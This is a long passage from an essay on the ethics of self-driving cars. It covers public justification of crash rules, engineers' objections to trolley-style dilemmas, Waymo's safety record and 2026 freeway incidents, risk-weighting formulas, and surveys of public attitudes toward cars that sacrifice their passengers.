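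The floor might require cars to put human life before property and forbid them to give anyone's life less weight because of race, religion or gender. It might also set a minimum weight, such as 0.5, for people who cross illegally. Societies A and B could then keep their different weights of 0.7 and 0.9. Each society could also choose its own balance between safety and journey times. German law, which bans weighing lives by personal features, already has roughly this structure.

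Defenders of public justification think that when acceptable reasons support several different rules, the people who will live under the rule are entitled to choose among them. They do not claim, as limited relativists do, that local beliefs make a local rule right.

How much a shared minimum standard should require is itself a moral question. If it bars cars from considering age, as German law does, a country whose citizens overwhelmingly want cars to spare children cannot have such cars. If it allows cars to consider age, a seventy-year-old could again lose some protection by crossing a border. A stricter standard gives people more equal protection, but fewer people will agree on everything in it.

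### When shared reasons run out

Critics call public justification indeterminate because it does not settle what a car with failed brakes should do. Its defenders can accept this and still think it improves the final decision. Suppose a legislature chooses between 0.7 and 1 as the weight for people who cross illegally, and 0.7 wins. Legislators who voted for 1 can still accept the reason for the rule, that people should bear some responsibility for dangers they create, even if they would have given it less importance. They could not accept the reason for a rule that gave pedestrians less weight for being poor.

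This works only if the vote reveals something about people's reasons. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare referendums with collective reflective equilibrium on whether people's responsibility for their own health should affect their medical care. They argue that referendums often miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. A vote to stay in lane would not show whether voters blamed the pedestrians or disliked the high risk to the passenger, and these reasons support different rules for pedestrians who cross legally. Savulescu helped to design collective reflective equilibrium, so he is not a neutral judge, but this criticism of referendums is fair.

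Brändle and Schmidt suggest that if citizens share very few commitments, self-driving cars could, as a stopgap, follow roughly the same rules as human drivers. They find this unsatisfactory because traffic law relies on human abilities that are hard to program, such as anticipating what others will do, and because using the same rules would waste the chance to give cars better rules than people can follow.

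Brändle and Schmidt also consider banning self-driving cars. If every self-driving car followed utilitarian rules, a Kantian might be unable to use one in good conscience, and could lose access to transport as these cars replaced others. They doubt that anyone could justify this to the Kantian. But a ban would also need to be justified, especially to people whom human drivers would kill but self-driving cars would not.

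### The charge of liberal bias

Rawls required rules to be acceptable only to reasonable citizens, who regard others as free and equal and are willing to live with them on fair terms. A person who thinks that members of a lower caste matter less therefore cannot veto a rule that treats all castes equally. Critics object that Rawls claims to be impartial between moral outlooks but assumes liberal values from the start.

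Defenders of this view can reply that every way of settling the disagreement needs some moral premise. People who want a vote assume that citizens deserve an equal say, and Pölzler's relativistic car follows local beliefs because local people's lives are at stake. The premise that citizens are free and equal is also compatible with many religions and moral theories.

This is a good reply within a liberal democracy, and Brändle and Schmidt limit their argument to such countries. It does not help a manufacturer that sells cars where the government rejects equality. To defend the same floor there, the manufacturer would need an argument that applies everywhere, such as Berlin's claim about shared human values or one of the universalist arguments.

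Some philosophers also doubt that liberal ideals support public reason as firmly as its defenders think. In *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, Andersson examines Neufeld's appeal to political autonomy and a similar appeal to the value of political community. He argues that in realistic circumstances both values will often become reasons to oppose public reason. If he is right, its defenders need a different account of these ideals or a different argument.

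### One car, one action

Many political disagreements allow a compromise. Yaacov imagines a care robot whose patient, a man with severe cognitive impairment, is resisting essential treatment. The robot could respect several values at once by combining light sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance. A car with failed brakes has no such compromise available, because it must either swerve or stay on course.

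A rule, however, covers many crashes, so it can contain a compromise that no single action could. In the brake-failure example, harm minimisation and the maximin rule conflict only over passenger risks between 50% and 100%. A legislature could divide this range and have the car swerve when the passenger's risk is below 75%. The car would then swerve at 60%, as harm minimisation requires, and stay in its lane at 80%, as the maximin rule requires. If the two sides agreed to this only because neither could defeat the other, it would be the kind of bargain that Brändle and Schmidt consider unstable. But both sides might also think that dividing the range was fair to people who disagree.

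The car could also choose at random. If it were equally likely to stay or swerve, each pedestrian's risk of death before the choice would be 25% and the passenger's 40%, with 0.9 expected deaths. That is more than if the car always swerved, but nobody's initial risk would be as high as 50%. But many people would dislike a car that tosses a coin. In one study that Savulescu and colleagues describe, only two of 109 participants chose a coin toss when they could save either one person or five. The passenger might also find little comfort in having had a fair chance once the car had begun to swerve.

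Compromise is easier in ordinary driving because speeds and distances can be set anywhere between what different people want. If some citizens want cars to pass cyclists at a distance of one metre and others want two, the law can require a metre and a half.

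## The view that crash dilemmas are the wrong question

Every journey involves choices about speed and passing distance, which allow this kind of compromise, but most cars will probably never face a crash dilemma. Some engineers conclude that the argument over whom a car should hit has little practical importance. They think a well-designed car stays out of such situations, brakes when something goes wrong, and obeys the law.

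### Avoid, brake and obey

David Twohig, who used to work for the American robotaxi company Waymo, thinks the trolley problem for cars is a myth. He argues in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, a French article published by Caradisiac in August 2026, that a self-driving car should in theory never end up unable to prevent an accident. Human drivers often run out of options because they were going too fast or noticed a danger too late. A car that monitors every direction at once, and always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, should start braking long before it would have to choose between two people.

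If the car runs out of room, there is a case for braking in a straight line. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, summarise an argument by Davnall based only on physics. Tyres have limited grip, and a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for braking, so any collision happens at a higher speed. The argument is weaker when one person is farther away than the other, because the car might stop before reaching the farther one.

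A real car also lacks much of the information given in crash dilemmas. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that it cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or whether they are wearing seat belts. It cannot predict whether a crash will kill someone or seriously injure them, either.

In the brake-failure example, an engineer could object that no car would have the figures of 50% and 80%, and that the solution to failing brakes is a second set of brakes. A second set would help, but it can fail too, and the software would then still determine what the car does. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo. If self-driving cars drove that far and met a genuine dilemma once every billion miles, there would be about 3,200 dilemmas a year. If the two actions in each differed by 0.2 expected deaths, as in the brake-failure example, the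 choice of rule would change the expected number of deaths by about 640 a year.

The rate of one in a billion is invented, but it shows that an event almost no passenger will experience can still matter to a government. Such a low rate also supports the engineers' priorities, because if self-driving cars prevent as many deaths as Pölzler expects, delaying them for long to settle the rule for dilemmas could lead to far more deaths than choosing the wrong rule.

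Not everyone who builds or regulates the cars dismisses the question. For *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts, including 33 with direct experience of developing self-driving cars and three who worked on regulating them. The interviewers asked whether a car's decision to kill someone differs from a human driver's. Sixteen experts said the car does not really decide, because its behaviour comes from its designers, its training data or other outside factors. One of them thought programming cars for dilemmas would be good for society, because it would "force us to really specify in code" what our principles are.

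Other experts disliked the idea that every car would react identically, and saw value in the variety of human responses. Some preferred to leave the decision to the car, because a driver in an emergency acts on reflex. These interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, mostly with people working in Europe and the United States. Too few people were interviewed to estimate how common each opinion is, but their answers show that not everyone in the industry agreed with Twohig.

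### The record on the road

The engineers' best evidence is that driverless cars now travel long distances and injure few people. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

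| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, independently reached a similar conclusion. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Its study covered a wider range of crashes than Waymo's, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

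Many of the remaining crashes look nothing like a trolley problem. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County that year, and its car was standing still in 82 of them. In one, a truck rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a light. There have also been a few fatal crashes, but the newspaper found that the Waymo cars involved did not appear to be at fault.

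This record applies only to the conditions in which the cars drive. Matthew Raifman, who studies self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that they are "likely quite safer than human drivers" in most conditions, but only where they are currently allowed to operate. These places mostly have mild weather, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

Recent incidents on freeways have also cast doubt on the claim that the cars obey the law. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed, active construction zone on Route 101 near San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the state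 banned the company's cars from freeways on 11 November and called them an "imminent hazard". Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The company said nobody was hurt in the construction zones. Engineers can reasonably treat such incidents as faults to repair, since nobody thinks the cars should have behaved as they did. But if a manufacturer's cars sometimes fail to recognise what the law requires, it cannot settle moral questions by promising that they will obey the law.

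Choosing a car's speed means choosing a level of risk, even if the car then brakes perfectly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who was walking to school in Santa Monica. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* reports that the child was apparently fine and that the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to 6 before the impact. The speed limit there was 15 when children were present.

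The car did what engineers recommend, and it faced no dilemma. However, a car's braking distance increases with the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 takes the same distance as stopping from about 16, because 17² − 6² = 253 and the square root of 253 is 15.9. If the car had been travelling at 15 and had braked just as hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching the child.

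One expert whom Milford and colleagues interviewed used speeding near a school to show what software can do. Changing the habits of every driver in the area might take 40 years, the expert said, while a company could update all its cars by the next day. But the company would still have to choose whether its cars should drive at 10 or 15 near schools. Braking technology doesn't determine which speed is right, and neither does a speed limit, which sets only a maximum.

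### The statistical trolley problem

Azim Shariff, from the Moral Machine team, thinks ordinary driving contains its own version of the trolley problem, which he and his colleagues call the statistical trolley problem. In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), he describes a car with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. If cars always drove slightly closer to the bicycle lane, they might hit other vehicles slightly less often and cyclists slightly more often. The car's position would almost never matter on a single journey, but over millions or billions of journeys it would affect how many cyclists and how many passengers die.

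Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, agree with the engineers that crash dilemmas are unrealistic, but regard them as models that help the public understand trade-offs hidden in software. They ask readers to imagine one car whose accidents kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, and another whose accidents kill one passenger for every seven pedestrians.

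Suppose two models of car are each involved in 24 deaths a year. The first kills 8 passengers and 16 pedestrians, and the second kills 3 passengers and 21 pedestrians. A comparison of overall safety would not distinguish them, but a buyer would have a selfish reason to choose the second, and pedestrians would have good reason to object.

Governments have faced a similar trade-off with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some large cars. Bull bars disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and many regulators banned them. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether regulators should treat driving software the same way. That would be harder because, unlike a bull bar, a tendency to drive a few centimetres closer to cyclists might be visible only in the statistics.

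Federal crash reports alone do not yet allow regulators to calculate the ratios that Bonnefon and colleagues describe. Waymo explains that the reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people injured at each level of severity.

The statistical trolley problem shows that some questions from crash dilemmas, such as how to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, also arise in ordinary driving. It gives less support to questions about people's personal features, such as whether a cyclist is a doctor. A car chooses its position in a lane many times an hour, and there is ordinarily no reason for that choice to depend on such features.

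The two problems also differ morally. The single workman on Foot's track loses his life so that others can live, whereas cyclists who get less protection than passengers may still be safer than they were among human drivers. Waymo's figures suggest that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all gained, by 82% to 93%, but each figure is based on fewer than ten Waymo crashes, so the differences may be due to chance. If everyone gains, nobody has to be sacrificed, though people can still disagree about who should gain most.

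### The ethics of risk

A third option is to set crash dilemmas aside but treat ordinary driving as a moral problem. Philosophers call this approach the ethics of risk. It concerns which risks people may impose on one another, so it applies whenever a car moves. Geisslinger and colleagues used it in their work on how a car should plan its path.

An example with invented figures shows why it matters whether a car considers the harm a collision would do as well as its probability. A car passing between a truck and a cyclist can stay in the middle or move slightly towards the truck. Hitting the truck would do 1 unit of harm, mainly to the car's passenger, and hitting the cyclist would do 5 units, mainly to the cyclist.

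| Per million passes | In the middle | Closer to the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the truck | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Collisions with the cyclist | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All collisions | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Harm to the passenger | 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Harm to the cyclist | 1.0 × 5 = 5.0 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 |
| Total expected harm | 6.0 | 4.5 |

An engineer whose only goal is to avoid collisions would keep the car in the middle. Moving towards the truck causes slightly more collisions but a quarter less harm. The goal of avoiding collisions is not morally neutral, because it treats hitting a truck and hitting a cyclist as equally bad.

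This improvement raises the passenger's risk by half, or 0.5 units, and lowers the cyclist's by 2 units. A manufacturer that valued its passengers more than four times as highly as cyclists would therefore keep the car in the middle of the lane. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour their customers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2014 Google patent that describes how a car could position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk.

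A utilitarian, an egalitarian and someone who gives priority to the worst-off could all support moving towards the truck, because it lowers the total harm, narrows the gap between the two people from 4 units to 1.5, and lowers the highest risk from 5 to 3. This agreement is an advantage over the brake-failure example, which divides them.

### A formula and its weights

Geisslinger and colleagues looked for a formula that a car could apply to every manoeuvre. They considered three principles and found that each gives unacceptable results when used alone.

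Minimising total risk ignores who bears it. Making risks as equal as possible can lead to far more harm than necessary. If the car can either kill two people for certain or expose one of them to a 1% chance of a scratch, strict equality favours killing both, because they are then treated the same. Avoiding the greatest possible harm also fails, because it ignores how likely the harm is and how many people would suffer it. A car following this principle would inflict nearly fatal injuries on a whole crowd to avoid a 1% chance of killing one person.

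They therefore combined the three principles, each with its own weight, in a cost function that they later developed into the risk cost of their 2022 program. The original version adds up the risks, and the differences in risk between people, instead of averaging them, and has no discount for responsibility. It also gives less importance to risks further in the future, because the car can probably still avoid a danger that is five seconds away.

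They also applied the formula to the trolley problem. If the car must kill either one person or five, the greatest harm to any one person is death in both cases. The differences in risk also add up to 5 in both cases, because each of the five people differs from the one. Only the total risk differs, so the car kills the one person if total risk has any weight. If hitting the five would only injure them, with a harm of 0.2 each, both totals are 1. The other two terms then favour hitting the five.

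These answers seem sensible, but the formula leaves out one of the oldest questions about the trolley problem, which is whether killing is worse than letting die. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a self-driving car has no initial setting like that of a railway switch, since its software actively calculates every path. The formula therefore makes no distinction between steering towards someone and failing to steer away. Someone who thinks killing is worse would object to the formula's structure, whatever the weights.

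The rest of the disagreement returns over how to set the weights. Suppose the car from the earlier example could move even closer to the truck, raising the chance of hitting the truck to 2.4 per million passes and lowering the chance of hitting the cyclist to 0.45.

| | Closer to the truck | Very close to the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Cyclist's risk | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Total risk | 4.5 | 4.65 |
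| Difference in risk | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Greatest possible harm | 5 | 5 |

The second move increases total risk by 0.15 but reduces the difference by 1.35, so the car should make it unless total risk has more than nine times the weight of equality. A utilitarian and an egalitarian would both make the first move from the middle of the lane, but only the egalitarian would make the second. They disagree even though no one is about to crash.

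Geisslinger and colleagues suggest setting the weights by starting from studies of people's moral intuitions and combining the results with legal and ethical principles, such as human dignity. A government that adopted their formula would still have to decide whether the weights should come from philosophers, local opinion, voters or owners, and how to justify them to people who preferred different ones. Each decision would have lower stakes than one in a crash dilemma, but there would be far more decisions.

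### Where Germans would put the car

In a survey conducted in December 2021 and published in 2024, researchers asked 1,807 people in Germany to make this kind of choice. The participants were representative of the population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and region. Each saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide it left or right in 99 small steps. The researchers explained that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that it became more likely as the car got closer to either side. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision.

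The survey used 29 versions of the scene, but each person saw only one. In some versions, the car on one side held one person and the car on the other held up to five. When the numbers were unequal, participants on average moved the self-driving car towards the vehicle with fewer people. They accepted more collisions in exchange for a lower chance of the deadliest one, which a car programmed only to avoid collisions would not do.

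Participants made much the same choice when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle increased their own chance of dying. The researchers invited some participants back to check that they understood this. They asked 51 people to place the car where a collision was least likely, and the average position was almost exactly in the middle. In a final question, 92% of the 108 people who returned correctly said the middle was safest.

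This result differs from the earlier finding that people want their own car to protect them in a crash dilemma. People may be more willing to accept a tiny risk for the sake of others than a certain death, which would make conflicts between principle and self-interest milder in ordinary driving. But accepting a risk in an online survey has no real consequences. The researchers acknowledged that participants might not have identified with the imaginary passenger, and suggested repeating the experiment with people who would lose money in a crash. The survey also covered only one country, though a later study extended the work to eight.

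Cyclists received slightly more space than a car with one occupant, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. As the number of people in the car on the other side increased, participants moved the self-driving car closer to the cyclist. The survey did not measure how people would weigh a cyclist's greater vulnerability, because every collision in it was fatal to everyone. This limits its help in choosing weights for the truck example. We also cannot tell from the average positions whether most people moved the car a little or a minority moved it a long way, which a programmer who wanted to respect disagreement would need to know.

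## Why people reject a framework they judge to be right

The German participants who could move a car left or right accepted a slightly higher risk to themselves to protect more people. In a crash dilemma that risk is far greater, and many people who think a car should sacrifice its passenger also say they would not buy one that did.

People who reject a framework they judge to be right may be putting themselves first, or they may be making a mistake, for example about how safely they drive. They may also have a moral reason that the framework leaves out. A law can restrain self-interest and better information can correct a mistake, but a framework that leaves out a moral reason needs to change.

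### Six American surveys

The best-known evidence comes from six online surveys in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016. Each survey had 182 to 451 participants, all living in the United States. In most scenarios, a car would certainly kill either its passenger or one or more pedestrians.

| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
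|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it would save one, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member rides with you? | median of 19 out of 100 for a harm-minimising car, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
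| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between different programs? | a program that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | average support below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government makes it minimise deaths? | median of 21 out of 100, compared with 59 without the regulation |

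In the first survey, participants also rated the most moral way to program a car, from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise deaths). The median answer was 85. Their median prediction of how manufacturers would program cars was 70.

In the third survey, imagining a family member in the car made people judge the sacrifice less moral. Their average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale, but they still did not want to buy the car.

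The fourth survey showed that participants had no general objection to sacrificing one person for many. They rated a program that would kill a passer-by to save ten people highly on every question, including whether they would buy a car that used it. They also gave high moral ratings to a program that would kill the passenger to save ten, but were significantly less willing to buy a car with that program.

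Participants in the fifth survey were more willing to require sacrifices from software than from human drivers. But average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice a passenger to save ten people was only about 40 out of 100.

The participants were paid volunteers answering questions about cars that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion might change. People also had reasons other than ethics to hesitate, since the median likelihood of buying was just 50 even for a car that would always protect them.

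The researchers call the pattern a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each person is tempted to ride in a car that protects them, as in the prisoner's dilemma over settings. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, such as requirements that parents vaccinate children before they start school. Here, regulation might put off so many buyers that it caused more deaths than it prevented.

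### The ethical opt-out

In a later chapter, Bonnefon and colleagues called the wider problem the "ethical opt-out", which means refusing to buy, use or permit a machine because one rejects the ethics it follows. Even if ethicists agreed on the best rule for self-driving cars, the rule would save nobody if people refused to use the cars. The same problem arises with other technologies, since people can decline to register as organ donors and American voters can elect judges who promise not to use sentencing software.

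Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a country would have 100 road deaths a week if people did all the driving, 20 if everyone used self-driving cars that protected their passengers, and 19 if everyone used cars that minimised deaths. If 59% of people used the protective cars and the rest drove themselves, there would be 0.59 × 20 + 0.41 × 100 = 53 deaths a week. If only 21% used the harm-minimising cars, there would be 0.21 × 19 + 0.79 × 100 = 83. The better rule saves at most one life a week, while its unpopularity costs 30. (The percentages come from the median answers in the sixth survey, which are not real market shares.)

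Judging by the same figures, people who opt out may not be protecting themselves. If the law allows only harm-minimising cars, the alternative is to drive themselves, which is much more dangerous than riding in a car that might, very rarely, sacrifice its passenger. Someone who only wanted to survive should accept the harm-minimising car, provided passengers share in the safety gains.

One possible mistake is that people overestimate how safely they drive. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reports that the median driver in a representative American sample claimed to be in the top 25% and thought two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. If the average crash risk is 100, a driver who believes this puts their own risk at about 33, so a self-driving car with a risk of 20 seems to offer a much smaller safety gain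 than it does.

Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames the same illusion for the slow acceptance of self-driving cars. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing at dark junctions, and the incident made the news although nobody was hurt. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers.

Overconfidence can explain why someone refuses every self-driving car, but not why people prefer the protective model to the harm-minimising one, since both may drive equally well. A likelier mistake behind that preference is giving too much weight to a vivid but extremely rare event, as Bonnefon and colleagues suspected people would.

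If rejection rests on mistakes, a government could educate the public or accommodate it. In the chapter on opting out, Bonnefon and colleagues call themselves "agnostic" about which it should do, but argue that it has to find out what people will accept in either case.

Bonnefon and colleagues are less neutral in their 2024 review. They would probably follow the experts when experts agree and the public is divided, and explain the reasons clearly. They are less sure what to do when the public is united against the experts, though psychologists may be able to show that the public view comes from bias. If the experts reasonably disagree, as they do over the brake-failure example, Bonnefon and colleagues think it may be right to follow a public consensus, once researchers have checked that it does not reflect prejudice and that it still appears when the method changes.

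### How perspective and time change people's answers

If self-interest explains the rejection, people's answers should depend on where they imagine themselves. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues tested this in seven studies, reported in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019). Participants imagined being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and chose whom the car should kill. In the first four studies, some had 5 seconds to decide and others had 30. The table gives the percentage who chose to kill the pedestrian in two of these studies.

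| Imagined role | One passenger, 5 seconds | One passenger, 30 seconds | Two passengers, 5 seconds | Two passengers, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17% | 24% | 4% | 60% |
| Passenger | 22% | 41% | 29% | 50% |
| Observer | 22% | 29% | 26% | 42% |

When there was one life on each side, the odds of choosing to kill the pedestrian were about 1.8 times higher among people who imagined being the passenger than among those who imagined being the pedestrian. But most people who imagined being the passenger still chose their own death, which we would not expect if they were simply selfish.

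Time had a larger effect. Frank and colleagues think that people in a hurry follow a simple rule against harming pedestrians, while people with more time count lives. The jump from 4% to 60% is large, but each figure comes from only about 50 people.

Participants could overrun the time limit, so the researchers excluded people who took too long in the 5-second groups and people who answered within seven seconds in the 30-second groups. In the first study, this removed almost a quarter of the sample. It left naturally quick people in the 5-second groups and naturally slow people in the 30-second groups, so some of the difference between them may not be due to the time they had to think.

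In other studies in the series, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would choose to kill the pedestrian rather than the passenger, although nobody could steer the car from either seat. Participants were less likely to kill a pedestrian who crossed against a red light than one who crossed legally. The researchers had expected the opposite, and respondents to the Moral Machine gave jaywalkers less protection. The red-light result barely reached statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

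Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) varied the number of people at risk more widely in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, which reports four experiments with 1,390 participants in Germany. Whatever the numbers, people who imagined being a pedestrian were more willing to sacrifice the passengers than people who imagined being a passenger. But larger numbers could outweigh self-protection, since most people who imagined being a passenger were willing to die to save two or more pedestrians.

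People might say this to look noble, so Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment with an indirect technique that hides each person's opinion. In one technique of this kind, participants consider two statements together, such as "the car should sacrifice me" and "I was born in November or December". They report only whether their answer is "exactly one is true" or "both or neither". About one in six people is born in those months, so researchers can calculate the share *s* of the group that accepts the sacrifice. If 40% answer "both or neither", then *s* × 1/6 + (1 − *s*) × 5/6 = 0.4, which makes *s* 65%.

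The experiment found no evidence that participants exaggerated their altruism to impress anyone. They may still be wrong about what they would accept in a real crash.

These findings conflict on one point with the American surveys, in which only 23% of participants approved of sacrificing a passenger to save a single pedestrian. Most people in the later experiments chose to do so. The difference may come from how the choice was presented. The American question seems to frame the passenger's death as a sacrifice that needs justification, while participants in the later experiments had to choose between two deaths shown side by side. Frank and colleagues also usually drew the passenger in what looks like the driver's seat, and their seating experiment suggests that this makes people less protective of the passenger.

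### Self-sacrifice in virtual reality

In one part of a virtual reality experiment by Bergmann and colleagues, participants steered along a mountain road and had four seconds to choose between hitting a group of people and driving into a chasm. They chose the chasm in 52% of cases when it saved two people, 63% when it saved four, and about 70% when it saved between five and seven. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that nobody could monitor their choices. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had already reported on the same experiment in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

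People given four seconds on the mountain road saved the larger number, while those given five seconds in the study by Frank and colleagues often did not. This may be because the larger group on the mountain road was on foot, so a quick reaction against hitting pedestrians would lead to the same choice as counting lives. People can also count quickly when everyone at risk is a pedestrian. In another part of the virtual reality experiment, 95% of choices spared the larger of two groups.

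This willingness to die is harder to reconcile with the refusal to buy a harm-minimising car. The virtual chasm was not dangerous, and the screen went black before any collision. Bergmann and colleagues accept that a simulator may not trigger real survival responses. A buyer also makes a lasting decision, often for a family, while each participant was alone in the virtual car.

In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (2019), Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues found that people who saw a crash from a pedestrian's position preferred to endanger the people in the car instead of themselves. They did not prefer to save themselves when that meant endangering other pedestrians. Self-interest would favour saving themselves in both cases, so some of what looks like selfishness may be a moral view that people in cars should bear the danger cars create.

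### Objections to a machine deciding at all

People in the simulator made the decision themselves, while the buyer of a self-driving car leaves it to software. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), asked Americans and Canadians how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program.

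Participants might have assumed that a program would decide badly, so Bigman and Gray stated the outcome in some medical and military scenarios. In one, either a computer or a doctor decided to give an injured child risky surgery, and the surgery succeeded. Participants still found the decision less acceptable from the computer (2.71) than from the doctor (3.43). They doubted that machines can fully think or feel, and across the studies these doubts statistically explained much of the aversion to machines making moral decisions.

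The researchers then looked for ways to reduce it. Giving the computer an emotional voice made no significant difference. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 wanted a doctor advised by the computer, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone.

A better record made people more accepting of the computer only when they had to choose between it and the doctor. Given that choice, 72% of participants chose a computer that succeeded 95% of the time over a doctor who succeeded 75% of the time. But participants who rated just one decision-maker were no more accepting of a computer with a 95% success rate than of one with a 75% rate, even though the researchers had told them that doctors average 75%. Publishing safety figures for self-driving cars next to those for human drivers may therefore do little to reduce the aversion, unless people have to choose between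 the two.

Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, used the Chinese survey platform Credamo to test the aversion in crash dilemmas. They told participants that the software drove as well as an experienced human driver. When the choice was between saving the person in the driver's seat and saving two pedestrians, participants rated the human 4.00 out of 5 as a decision-maker and the software 2.27.

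The gap between the human's and the software's ratings halved once participants learned what the decision-maker had done. When the decision-maker saved the driver and killed the two pedestrians, the rating fell from 4.03 to 2.92 for a human and rose from 2.24 to 2.77 for software. Participants disliked the idea of software deciding much more than they disliked this particular decision.

People also seem to expect different ethics from machines. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz gave people a dilemma in which a robot or a human could sacrifice one person to save four. People blamed the robot more for doing nothing and the human more for acting. Kallioinen and colleagues likewise found a stronger preference for minimising harm when the car drove itself. Yet Myers and Everett report in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people distrust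 moral advisors who give utilitarian advice. Someone may want a car to minimise harm in a crash without trusting a machine that reasons this way in general.

The aversion to machine decisions would be a mistake if only outcomes mattered. A critic could argue that a decision to let someone die should come from a being that understands death and can answer for its choice. This argument is weaker for cars than for machines that form their own views, because people can write a car's rule in advance and answer for it themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues also point out that tragic decisions can cause lasting distress to the people who make them but not to machines, which is an argument for delegating these decisions.

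### Whether intuitions are evidence

Psychologists can discover what influences a judgment without discovering whether it is right. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think we can still use such discoveries to decide which intuitions to distrust. Their main example is a version of the trolley problem in which a bystander can save five people only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think pushing him is wrong, although they would turn a trolley onto one person to save five.

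Greene traces much of the difference to an emotional reaction against harming someone with one's own hands. Singer adds that our ancestors could kill only at close range, so they evolved a strong reaction to pushing and hitting, but none to pulling a switch. He sees no moral difference between killing someone by pushing them and killing someone by pulling a switch. If he is right, our horror at pushing the man is no reason to reject a theory that judges actions by how many lives they save.

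The philosopher Selim Berker objected that the argument's conclusion depends entirely on its moral premise. The experiments may show that people react to physical contact, but not that physical contact is morally irrelevant. In a passage that Bergmann and colleagues quote, Greene agrees that moral conclusions need a moral premise. He maintains that the science is still useful, because an experiment can reveal that a judgment depends on something few people would defend once they noticed it.

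The intuition in the seating experiment is easy to dismiss, because hardly anyone would argue that a passenger deserves less protection for sitting in the front of a car that nobody can steer. A parent's preference for their own child is much harder to dismiss. Evolution explains why parents have it, but that doesn't show the preference is unjustified, just as an evolutionary explanation of why people dislike pain doesn't show that pain is harmless.

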